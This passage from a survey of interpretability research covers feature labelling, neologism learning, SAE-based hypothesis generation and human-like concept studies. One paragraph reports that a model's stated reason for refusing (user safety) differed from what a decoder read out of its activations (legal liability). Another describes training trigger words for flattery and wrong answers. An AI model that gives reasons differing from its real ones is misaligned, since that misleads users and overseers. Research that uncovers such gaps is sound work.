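The authors compared these descriptions with Neuronpedia-style ones, also written by GPT-5. They measured generative accuracy, which is whether text written from a description activates the feature, and predictive accuracy, which is how well the description predicts the feature's activity on existing text. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

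| Layer | Generative accuracy: Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy: SAGE | Predictive accuracy: Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

At layer 23, the descriptions became twice as good at producing activating text but barely better at predicting activity. A description can therefore do reasonably well on the usual test of predicting a feature's activity and still fail to produce text that activates the feature. Han and colleagues sampled only ten features per layer, so the individual figures are rough.

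### When the label names the wrong thing

A description may fail more subtly, by naming a concept when the feature tracks a word that accompanies it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, which overlaps with the project on components, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that other researchers would identify as representing reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait", into text that involved no reasoning.

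Between 45% and 90% of the features fired after this change. A language model wrote further counterexamples for the rest. Some were passages without reasoning that activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that no longer activated it. No feature passed all the tests. The criteria were strict, since a feature had to respond to reasoning however it was phrased, and many features together could still represent reasoning.

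The team's mathematical model suggests why SAEs might favour such words. Suppose activations on reasoning text contain a fixed cue of strength 1, such as "wait", plus a varied remainder with the same total strength spread over 100 perpendicular directions. Each direction then has a typical strength of 0.1. With λ = 0.5 in the standard sparsity penalty, the best code subtracts 0.25 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.25 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, while on average at most about 1.4% of the remainder's squared length survives. This holds even when the dictionary contains exactly the right directions.

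The forum method could easily miss this problem. If ChatGPT split "reasoning" into deduction, self-correction and so on, its sentences would probably contain words like "therefore" and "wait". The feature might then fire on every part and count as cleanly decomposed.

### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) started with a behaviour and checked what the model does, whereas the methods above start with a feature and check which text activates it. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained the word to stand for a concept such as flattery or wrong answers. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

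The team trained only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained it on 700 questions, each followed by a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer". A stronger model wrote answers that demonstrated the concept, and the rejected answers showed Gemma's normal behaviour.

For an answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives it, minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave before training. With y_c as the answer that shows the concept and y_r as the rejected one, the training loss has the form

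$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_c) - r(y_r)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_c)\big)$$

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The first term favours the concept answer over the rejected one. Training could satisfy this term by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability fell further, so the second term rewards raising the probability of the concept answer.

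To find out what the model had learned, the team asked for synonyms of the new word and also put twelve open-ended questions to the model, such as what kind of responses the word describes. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers to the questions into one long description. In the plug-in test, the synonym or description replaces the new word in the prompt, and the score shows how much of the behaviour it reproduces:

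$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \text{normal behaviour}}{\text{training examples} - \text{normal behaviour}}$$

Here x is the measured behaviour, such as the number of sentences or a judge's rating of flattery. A score of 0% means no change, and 100% means the model matched the training examples. The table shows results on 100 new questions.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
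| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked almost as well as the trained words, even though the team never trained the model to describe them. The exception was the frequent use of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred this from Gemma's overuse of "like" in its answers, not from anything Gemma wrote about the new word. If so, even the 32% reflects Gemini's observation of the behaviour more than Gemma's description of it.

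A high score also doesn't mean the description is accurate. The description for wrong answers was a set of instructions to sound confused, cut answers short, or reply with random characters. Following them made the model's answers even worse than the training examples, which is why the score was 127%, but a person wouldn't define "wrong" that way. The team tested only the description as a whole. Testing each instruction separately would show which ones matter and turn the description into a list of tested parts.

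Some of the model's synonyms, which the team calls machine-only synonyms, make no sense to people but still work. In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Another suggested synonym, "record", scored 0%.

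Other synonyms seem to be left over from the start of training. Each new word started with the embedding of an existing word, which was "single" for the concepts of flattery, refusal, wrong answers and the use of "like". The model's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which scored above 5%. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These synonyms probably describe the starting word more than the learned concept, and the plug-in test showed that most of them were weak.

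A prompt can also combine new words. The team trained three together, one each for short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. This last concept is hard to explain to a person. Asking for all three at once scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for a prompt with five examples instead. The team thinks the model learned part of the third concept from short answers that also happened to be probable. If so, training the words together helped because the concepts overlapped.

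### Predictive Concept Decoders

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a single system to describe activations in words. An encoder reduces each of a model's activations to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. A decoder, adapted from the same model, receives only those concepts and answers questions about what the model will do or what it has inferred about the user. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, its concepts have to be useful for many questions. When the model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. However, the concepts stopped becoming more interpretable with more data, and ordinary SAEs with 50 active features overtook them.

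### What each test would catch

The plug-in test doesn't involve a feature, but a researcher could adapt it by comparing the results of steering with a feature to the results of putting the feature's label in the prompt. The table shows how the three approaches would probably handle three kinds of mistake in a label.

| Mistake | A few sentences for each part | Near-miss sentences | Label put into the prompt |
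|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad: "negative contractions" for a feature that fires only on "can't" | Catches it, because the feature doesn't fire on the other contractions | Catches it | May miss it, because the model would write "can't" along with the others |
| Too narrow: "dogs" for a feature that fires on all pets | Misses it, because every part concerns dogs | Misses it unless the activating sentences include other pets | May catch it, if steering also produces text about cats |
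| Wrong kind: "reasoning" for a feature that fires on "wait" | Probably misses it | Catches it if a sentence uses "wait" without reasoning | May miss it, because a request for reasoning also produces "wait" |

Near-miss sentences are the strictest check on what activates a feature, but they work only if someone finds the right ones. Inserting the words that most activate a feature into unrelated text avoids some of this guesswork, because the words come from records of the feature's activations. The prompt test is the only one of the three that checks an effect on the model's behaviour. It is also the easiest to pass, since very different descriptions can produce the same behaviour, as "lack" did for brevity.

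## Concepts recovered from many small judgments

The methods in the previous section mostly looked for words to describe a given feature. Researchers can also recover concepts from a model's answers alone, by asking it thousands of small questions. Each question has two or three possible answers, so the results are easier to analyse than replies to an open question about an abstract word such as "evil". The approach comes from psychology, where researchers used it to study how people group everyday objects.

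### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model sees three items and picks the one that does not belong. Given a tomato, milk and a table, someone who picks the table has judged the tomato and the milk to be the most similar pair. The third item sets the context for comparing the other two. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine become the closest pair, and the tomato is the odd one out.

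Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, introduced a way to compute concepts from such choices, called SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding). SPoSE gives each object a list of numbers, one per dimension, and none of them can be negative. Each number is meant to be the amount of some property in the object, but nobody specifies the properties in advance. The similarity of objects i and j is the dot product of their lists:

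$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\, x_{jf}$$

The probability that k is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are, compared with the remaining pairs:

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose four objects have these values on three dimensions:

| | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
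| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 × 1 = 2, and the table has a similarity of 0 to both. The table is therefore the odd one out with probability e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%. If wine replaces the table, the similarity is 2 for tomato and milk, 1 for tomato and wine, and 4.5 for milk and wine, so the tomato is the odd one out with probability 90%.

In practice the choices are known and the numbers are not. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make this loss small:

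$$L = -\sum_t \log P(\text{choice } t) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_f x_{if}$$

The first term is small when the model assigns high probability to the choices people made. The second is a sparsity penalty like the one in an SAE.

Without these restrictions, the dimensions would be arbitrary, because rotating all the lists together leaves every dot product unchanged and so predicts the same choices. But rotating the food and drink dimensions by 45 degrees would turn milk's (1, 2) into (−0.71, 2.12), and SPoSE does not allow negative numbers.

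Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE to 1.45 million choices that people made among photographs of 1,854 objects. The fitted model had 49 dimensions, and a typical object had nonzero values on 14 of them. The dimensions predicted 63.7% of new choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree, no method could have exceeded about 67.3%. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses dimensions from human choices to align models that process both images and text.

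### ChatGPT and Gemini pick the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. The 1,854 objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so the team used the same 4.7 million that an earlier study had shown to 12,340 people. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names with short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs, as the people had.

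The team fitted SPoSE separately to each model's choices. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, and the team kept 66 to match the number from the human data. To estimate the best possible accuracy, the team gave each model the same 1,000 triplets 14 to 25 times and measured how consistent its answers were.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
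| Best possible accuracy | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human dimension | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Du and colleagues report that the dimensions reach 87% of the best possible accuracy for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini. Guessing alone would be right 33.3% of the time. The dimensions cover about 74% of the possible improvement over guessing for each model, compared with 91% for people. Some of the models' choices therefore follow a pattern that 66 such dimensions don't capture.

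The dimensions were mostly stable. When the team repeated the fitting 20 times from different starting values, 37 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions reappeared with an average correlation above 0.90, and none fell below 0.51. Gemini's were less stable, and one averaged 0.22.

SPoSE does not name its dimensions. For each dimension, ten of the researchers looked at the 12 objects with the highest values and wrote labels of one or two words, and the lead authors chose the final name. The names included "animal-related", "food-related" and "frozen treats". As with labels for SAE features, a name based on the top examples may not fit the rest of the dimension, and the procedure does not test whether it does.

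### How the models' dimensions compare with people's

Many of the models' dimensions had a human counterpart, but the standard for a match was loose, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in all three sets. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, while ChatGPT had no colour dimensions. In one triplet, people chose by redness and ChatGPT chose by whether the objects were protective.

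ChatGPT often drew finer distinctions, such as between wild animals and livestock, or between frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini split the human dimension for fluids into fluids and containers, and merged "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one dimension for insects. This resembles the splitting and merging of SAE features, although no SAE is involved.

The missing colours do not prove that ChatGPT lacked colour concepts. The descriptions it was given defined each kind of object, so they usually would not mention the colour of the particular object in the photograph. When Du and colleagues gave language models descriptions of the specific images, the models' choices became more like people's.

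To test whether the choices reflect a model's internals, the team studied two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-VL 7B. For each model, it computed similarities among 48 objects, once from the model's odd-one-out choices and once from its activations. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55 for Llama and 0.38 for Qwen. Qwen's choices matched human similarities better than its activations did (0.70 versus 0.42), while Llama's choices and activations matched them about equally well (0.51 and 0.49).

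Qwen's activations came from its image-processing component, which feeds into the language model that gives the answer. Similarities in later layers may therefore match its choices more closely. Even so, neither result supports treating the choices as a direct readout of the activations.

The choice of activations matters too. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B name things from their definitions and recorded its activations. Similarities between these activations predicted 52.4% of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Dimensions fitted directly to the human choices predict about 64%, so both methods miss some of the structure in those choices.

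### What makes a model's choices human-like

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties of a model predict human-like similarity judgments. The study tested 77 open models on 128 objects and collected 35,000 judgments from each model. The models had to say which of two items was more similar to a third, which is slightly different from the odd-one-out task.

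The team used each model's answers to place every object in a 30-dimensional space. It then rotated, shifted and scaled this arrangement to fit the one from human choices, and measured how much of the variation in the human arrangement it explained. Because the rotation mixes the dimensions, this measure compares the overall arrangement of objects and cannot show whether a model has a particular dimension, such as one for redness.

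Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good match with people. Models with larger activations and more neurons per layer also matched people better. A larger number of parameters predicted a better match on its own, but not once the analysis accounted for the other properties.

Training on images as well as text did not help, and it predicted a slightly worse match after accounting for other properties. Du and colleagues found that Gemini was more human-like than ChatGPT, which seems to conflict with this result, but Gemini saw the same photographs as the people did. Studdiford and colleagues gave every model only words and tested few models trained on images.

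Instruction tuning may have produced this result by changing how a model represents objects, or only by making the model better at answering the question. A base model with the same concepts could give noisier answers because it tends to continue text instead of following instructions. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, and the team describes its evidence as correlational.

General ability did not guarantee a close match to people. GPT-5.4 matched them less well than some open models that scored much lower on a test of difficult reasoning. FastText matched people notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models, so much of what this measure captures may be available from simple statistics about which words occur together.

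### Predicting scores from a few features

SPoSE needs choices between items. If each text has a score instead, such as the number of clicks on a headline, regression can find the properties that go with high and low scores. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a method for this, HypotheSAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*.

The method first converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model, and trains a small SAE on the embeddings. It then predicts the scores y from the strengths Z of the SAE's features, with one row per text and one column per feature:

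$$\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Each β measures how much a feature raises or lowers the predicted score. The penalty sets most β values to exactly zero, and the method adjusts λ until the desired number of features, such as 20, remains. GPT-4o then names each selected feature by comparing ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly.

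A name is useful only if it predicts the scores as well as the feature does. Movva and colleagues proved a bound on how much a name can lose. Let S be the gap between the average score of texts with a property and that of texts without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$S_{\text{name}} \ge S_{\text{feature}} - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\text{name absent}],\, \Pr[\text{feature silent}])}$$

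Precision is how often the feature fires on texts that fit the name, and recall is how often texts that activate the feature fit the name. If both are 90%, and the property and the feature are each absent from 95% of texts, δ is about 0.11. If the feature has a gap of 0.25, its name then has a gap of at least 0.14. If precision falls to 70%, δ rises to 0.32, which is larger than the feature's gap, so there is no longer a guarantee, though the name may still work.

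The team tested the method on pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown visitors one version of each headline at random. Headlines that referred to being surprised, shocked or unprepared tended to get more clicks (a gap of 0.16), while those that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer (−0.12). Of the 20 names, 15 were statistically significant predictors on headlines that the method had not used.

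Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 names passed this test, compared with at most 24 for three other methods. The test is stricter than many checks on feature labels because a language model applied each name to new texts without seeing the feature's activity. But together the 20 headline names scored only 0.69 at distinguishing more popular headlines from less popular ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

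A selected property can also be merely correlated with the cause. Upworthy's random assignment shows that one headline attracted more clicks than another, but the two may differ in several ways at once, so it doesn't show which difference mattered. Some names predict well but explain very little. For example, a competing method did slightly better on restaurant ratings partly by proposing "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating.

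HypotheSAEs can also use scores from a language model. If the model rated thousands of texts for danger, the same regression would find which properties of the texts correlate with its ratings.

### When the texts are models' own answers

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a related idea to answers that people have compared. A reward model scores answers and is used to train a language model to give the ones people prefer. The paper builds one on SAE features, then sorts the features by whether their activity goes with higher or lower human preference. Features for structured calculation and for ethical topics such as privacy went with higher preference. These features reflect human preferences as the reward model has learned them.

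Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models using a simpler calculation than regression. They ran other models' answers through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its SAE features fired on each answer. For each feature, they subtracted the share of one model's answers that activated it from the share of another's. A language model then described the largest differences, and a judge checked each description against every answer.

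They compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had "left the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle never mentioned a basket, answered under several interpretations and asked for more context.

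The team also compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Answers that acknowledged trade-offs became more common with each generation, and personalized offers to continue appeared starting with GPT-4.1. When the team asked the models to play characters, newer ones increasingly treated objects as if they were people, and GPT-5 almost always did.

In another case, the method found a pattern in the data used to train a model called Tulu 3. Answers to mathematical prompts tended to contain the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then tested the model on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. The model used it most for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding problems of that kind. The experiment is useful because it tested whether a pattern in the training data predicted the model's behavior.

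All the features in these comparisons belong to Llama, the reader. They describe the texts other models wrote, so they can't show that Grok-4 has a feature for ambiguity or uses one when it answers.

### Consistent choices that score like random ones

Consistent answers show that a model responds to the question, but not necessarily to the property the researcher cares about. For example, a model that always picked the object with the longest name would be perfectly consistent. SPoSE could fit its choices well using a dimension on which objects with short names score high, and that dimension would reappear on every run.

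In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) tested this gap with a guessing game. The model is given a pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and must choose one of six size descriptions to help a listener find the pair among 100 candidates. "About the size of a football" describes this pair best. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits a little worse but helps the listener more, because it fits fewer of the other objects. Huynh calculated how well each description fits from people's ratings of the objects' sizes.

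Huynh tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and calculated each model's choices in three ways, giving 21 combinations. In all 21, the model's choice both depended on the objects it was shown and stayed the same after the options were reordered, more often than its general preferences would explain. On a scale where the most helpful option scores 1, random choice averaged 0.46 and the best description averaged 0.69. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.67, and eight of the 21 combinations were statistically indistinguishable from random choice.

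The main test had 125 pairs, so it could have missed small advantages over random choice. However, the correlation between consistency and distance from random choice was only 0.30. One model had the fourth-highest consistency of the 21 combinations but scored within 0.022 of random choice.

The game measures helpfulness to a listener, not similarity, so these numbers don't apply to the odd-one-out task, but they show why stable dimensions need an outside reference. Du and colleagues used human choices as that reference, so the 31 and 42 matching dimensions are better evidence of human-like concepts than the stability of the dimensions across runs.

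### The items decide which concepts can appear

SPoSE cannot find a property that all the items share equally. Suppose every object in the set is an animal and has the value 2 on an "animal" dimension. This adds 4 to the similarity of every pair, so it multiplies every term in the formula by e⁴, which cancels. The predicted choices would be the same without the dimension, so the sparsity penalty would remove it. If the set also included furniture, SPoSE would find the dimension again.

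Properties that always occur together in the set cause a related problem. If every object in the set were exactly as red as it was fruit-like, no choice could separate the two properties, and the penalty would favour merging them into one dimension. Adding a fire engine would help to separate them. The 66 dimensions of ChatGPT and Gemini therefore describe how the models compare 1,854 common objects, and they may leave out distinctions that matter elsewhere.

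Studdiford and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the items. The match with people was better for inanimate objects, such as furniture and containers, than for animals and food, and it was worse for words with several meanings. But the 128 objects gave nearly the same match as the full set of 1,854, and instruction tuning again predicted a better match when they repeated the study with 213 emotion words. The conclusions about which models are more human-like seem more reliable than any particular list of dimensions.

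Regression on SAE features has the same limitation, because it can select only features in the dictionary. HypotheSAEs trains its SAE on the texts under study, so a property that never varies among them can't explain their scores. When two features fire on nearly the same texts, the penalty tends to drop one, even if it has the better name.

A ready-made dictionary can have gaps for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the SAE they used. They suggest that Goodfire, which trained it, removed many features related to harmful content. Using this dictionary to compare models could therefore miss some of the differences that matter most for safety.

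## What a model's answers show about abstract words

Objects such as tomatoes and tables suit odd-one-out questions because people can compare them by sight, taste or use. Abstract words such as "justice" and "theory" refer to nothing people can see, so several teams have asked language models open questions about these words and sorted the replies. The replies can directly name possible parts of a concept, but it is harder to tell whether those parts reflect the model's own associations or only what people tend to write about the word.

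### Listing what comes to mind

Psychologists study abstract concepts by asking people to list the properties a word brings to mind. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two such studies with 21 language models and compared their answers with those of the original human participants. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters.

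In the first experiment, the researchers asked each model to list four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, as spontaneously as possible. The prompt gave "sympathy" as an example, with the properties "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". These illustrate the four categories the researchers sorted the replies into: "hug" is sensorimotor, "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state, and "sun" is a verbal association.

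The second experiment used 236 abstract words, half of them for emotions. This time the model wrote five clues to help a partner guess each word, and the instructions ruled out mere associations such as "cat" for "dog". The four categories also changed, to taxonomic, entity, situation and introspective.

Each model answered ten times per word. Let h be the share of people's properties for word w that fall in category c, and m the model's share. The score is the correlation between the two across all words, averaged over the four categories:

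$$\bar r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c=1}^{4} \mathrm{corr}_w\,(h_{wc},\, m_{wc})$$

The score depends on which kinds of property each word receives. Suppose people list mostly social properties for "loyalty" and none for "theory". A model that did the reverse would produce the right number of social properties overall, but its correlation for social properties would be negative.

In a third experiment, the models gave ratings instead of lists. They scored 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and time, by stating how far they agreed with sentences like "I relate this word with human emotion." The last column of the table shows the estimated agreement between two groups of people.

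| Task | Best model | Median model | GPT-5.4 | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Write five clues | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Rate on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

The paper gives two figures for agreement between people on the ratings, 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in its appendix, and two for the best model on the clues, 0.33 and 0.36. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern. Models came fairly close to people when the question named the dimension, but remained far from them when the models had to choose the properties themselves.

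When listing properties, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored best on the first task and the much smaller Qwen3 8B did almost as well, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 0.26. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

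Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on word associations, but their category of verbal associations includes both loosely related words, such as "sun" for "sympathy", and abstract properties that describe the concept. "Fairness" as a property of "justice" would probably count, although it is close to a definition. Part of the excess may therefore come from models describing abstract words in abstract terms.

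A language model also sorted the replies. On the first task it agreed with an expert's labels 67% of the time, whereas the two human coders in the original study agreed with each other 77% of the time. But when the researchers sorted three models' replies by hand, the average score changed by only 0.014, so sorting errors can't explain the gap.

The gap between models and people is larger for abstract words, but it also exists for concrete ones. The researchers describe it as specific to abstract words because models did better on 119 concrete words in the second experiment. But the best model still reached only 0.53 on those words, while agreement between groups of people was above 0.9.

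### Ten runs are not ten people

Comparing the model with groups of people makes the gap look larger than it is. A group's average answers are much more regular than one person's, and repeated answers from one model may resemble one person's answers more than a group's average.

Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, compared how much people's and models' answers vary in word association, where a participant gives the first word that comes to mind. They gave 490 words to three open models, 100 times per word, and compared the answers with those of about 100 people per word. People gave an average of 38.4 different first answers to a word, while Mistral 7B gave 14.5, Llama 3.1 8B gave 6.8, and Qwen2.5 32B gave 1.4. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", while Qwen gave that answer every time.

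Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more frequent, made the two smaller models' answers more varied but less typical of human answers. Qwen's answers barely changed, and even at a temperature of 2 it gave only 2.6 different answers per word. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person who always gives the most common answers.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the second property-listing experiment, which had about 30 people per word. If two people's answers correlate at ρ on average, the averages of two panels of N people correlate at

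$$r_N = \frac{N\rho}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With N = 30 and a panel correlation of 0.91, ρ is about 0.25. One person would then correlate with the panel's average at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. A model whose ten runs all repeated one typical person's answers would get the same score. If the ten runs varied as much as ten people do, the model would score about 0.84.

The fair standard for a model is therefore between those two figures, depending on how much its answers vary. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.36, below even a single typical person, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with 0.91 suggests. Asking more often barely helps. When Chlapanis and colleagues ran Gemma 3 4B 100 times on the first task, it scored only 0.013 higher than with ten runs.

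### Features for emotion and the senses

The ratings show that models can judge how emotional or social a word is. Chlapanis and colleagues used published SAEs to look for the same information inside two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B.

The researchers first collected 426 nouns that earlier studies had rated as strongly sensory, emotional, social or abstract. Gemini wrote ten riddle-like sentences ending in each noun. The researchers deleted the noun and recorded which features fired when the model was about to write it. They kept the features that responded to at least five nouns from the same category. Then they ran the models on property-listing prompts for the 751 rated nouns and compared each feature's activity with people's ratings.

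For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did, although this was easy with the smaller model, whose ratings on sensory dimensions had a correlation of −0.09 with people's. The feature correlations are somewhat too high because the best of many features was chosen using the same ratings it was scored against, but with 751 nouns, chance alone would not come close to 0.6.

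A feature can correlate highly with a dimension without representing it. One feature that tracked ratings for emotion seemed to respond to emotional and motivational states. But a feature chosen for its match with movement was automatically described as "forceful or momentous events", and one chosen for time seemed to respond to advantages and setbacks.

The researchers also steered the 4B model by holding the best feature for each dimension at a high value while the model listed properties. The social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, and the emotion feature raised the share of internal states by 9.4 points. Sensory and movement features each added about 5 points to the sensorimotor share. The features can therefore influence the lists, but the researchers treat these results only as a check on what the features mean. Forcing a feature to be active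 does not explain why the model uses it so little when answering normally.

### Definitions under attack

A definition shows more about how a concept's parts fit together than a list of properties does. Philosophers test definitions by looking for counterexamples. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this in a loop. One copy of a model describes a case the current definition gets wrong, and another copy repairs the definition.

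They used ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "expert", "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each. In one set of chains, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds. In another, each step went at random to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 50 rounds. In half the chains the model saw all the earlier steps, and in the other half it saw only the current definition, but this made little difference.

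In the chain for "game", for example, the starting definition was "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Poker is still a game, so the definition was too narrow, and all five human judges and Opus accepted the objection. The counterexample to the repaired definition was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five human judges rejected it because they did not consider make-believe a game. Opus accepted it, appealing to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

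To track the content of the definitions, Drucker and Mahowald had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read all the definitions of a concept and extract 12 to 16 sub-concepts, which are conditions that a definition could require. For "to lie", these included believing the statement is false and intending to deceive. Claude then went through the definitions one at a time and marked each sub-concept as present or absent. The result is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each sub-concept and a column for each round.

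A simplified version for "game" might look like this. The entries are invented, but they follow the two objections.

| Sub-concept | Start | After the poker player | After make-believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| done for fun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| has rules | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here the second repair undoes the first. Something similar happened with "expert" in the real data, where the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, appeared or disappeared about four times in a ten-round chain. By contrast, giving up resentment was part of "to forgive" in almost every chain.

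A sub-concept that survives many different counterexamples is a better candidate for a real part of the model's concept than one that comes and goes. But all six Opus chains for a word began with the same human-written definition, so a condition could persist because Drucker put it there and no counterexample removed it. A language model did the tagging, so some changes in the table may be tagging errors.

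In the 50-round chains, Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after two rounds and about the same from then on. Their average length grew from 11 words to 95 as they listed more special cases. Opus judged 48% of the first counterexamples valid but only 9% of the last, so later repairs mostly answered invalid objections.

Even these figures may be generous. For 60 counterexamples from early rounds, the five human judges accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. The people often disagreed with each other as much as they did with Opus. If philosophers can't agree on whether a case counts as an accusation, a chain of models can't be expected to settle on one set of conditions.

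### A graph of linked concepts

Both of these methods start from a chosen word. Hong and You (*DecompressionLM*, 2026) instead sample a model's outputs on a whole subject and build a graph from the concepts that appear. They prompt the model to list concepts from the US bar exam, one per line, starting from any random concept. Other versions of the prompt cover radiology, aviation rules and the programming tool Git.

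Ordinary sampling picks each word at random, so repeated runs can give the same few answers and miss others. Hong and You choose answers more evenly by treating every possible output as a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives "negligence" a probability of 0.5 as the first concept, "contract" 0.3 and "hearsay" 0.2. Any number below 0.5 selects "negligence", and any number from 0.5 to 0.8 selects "contract". The stretch for "contract" is divided in the same way among its possible continuations. The method takes a series of numbers that fill the line evenly, such as 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8, and generates the text that each one selects.

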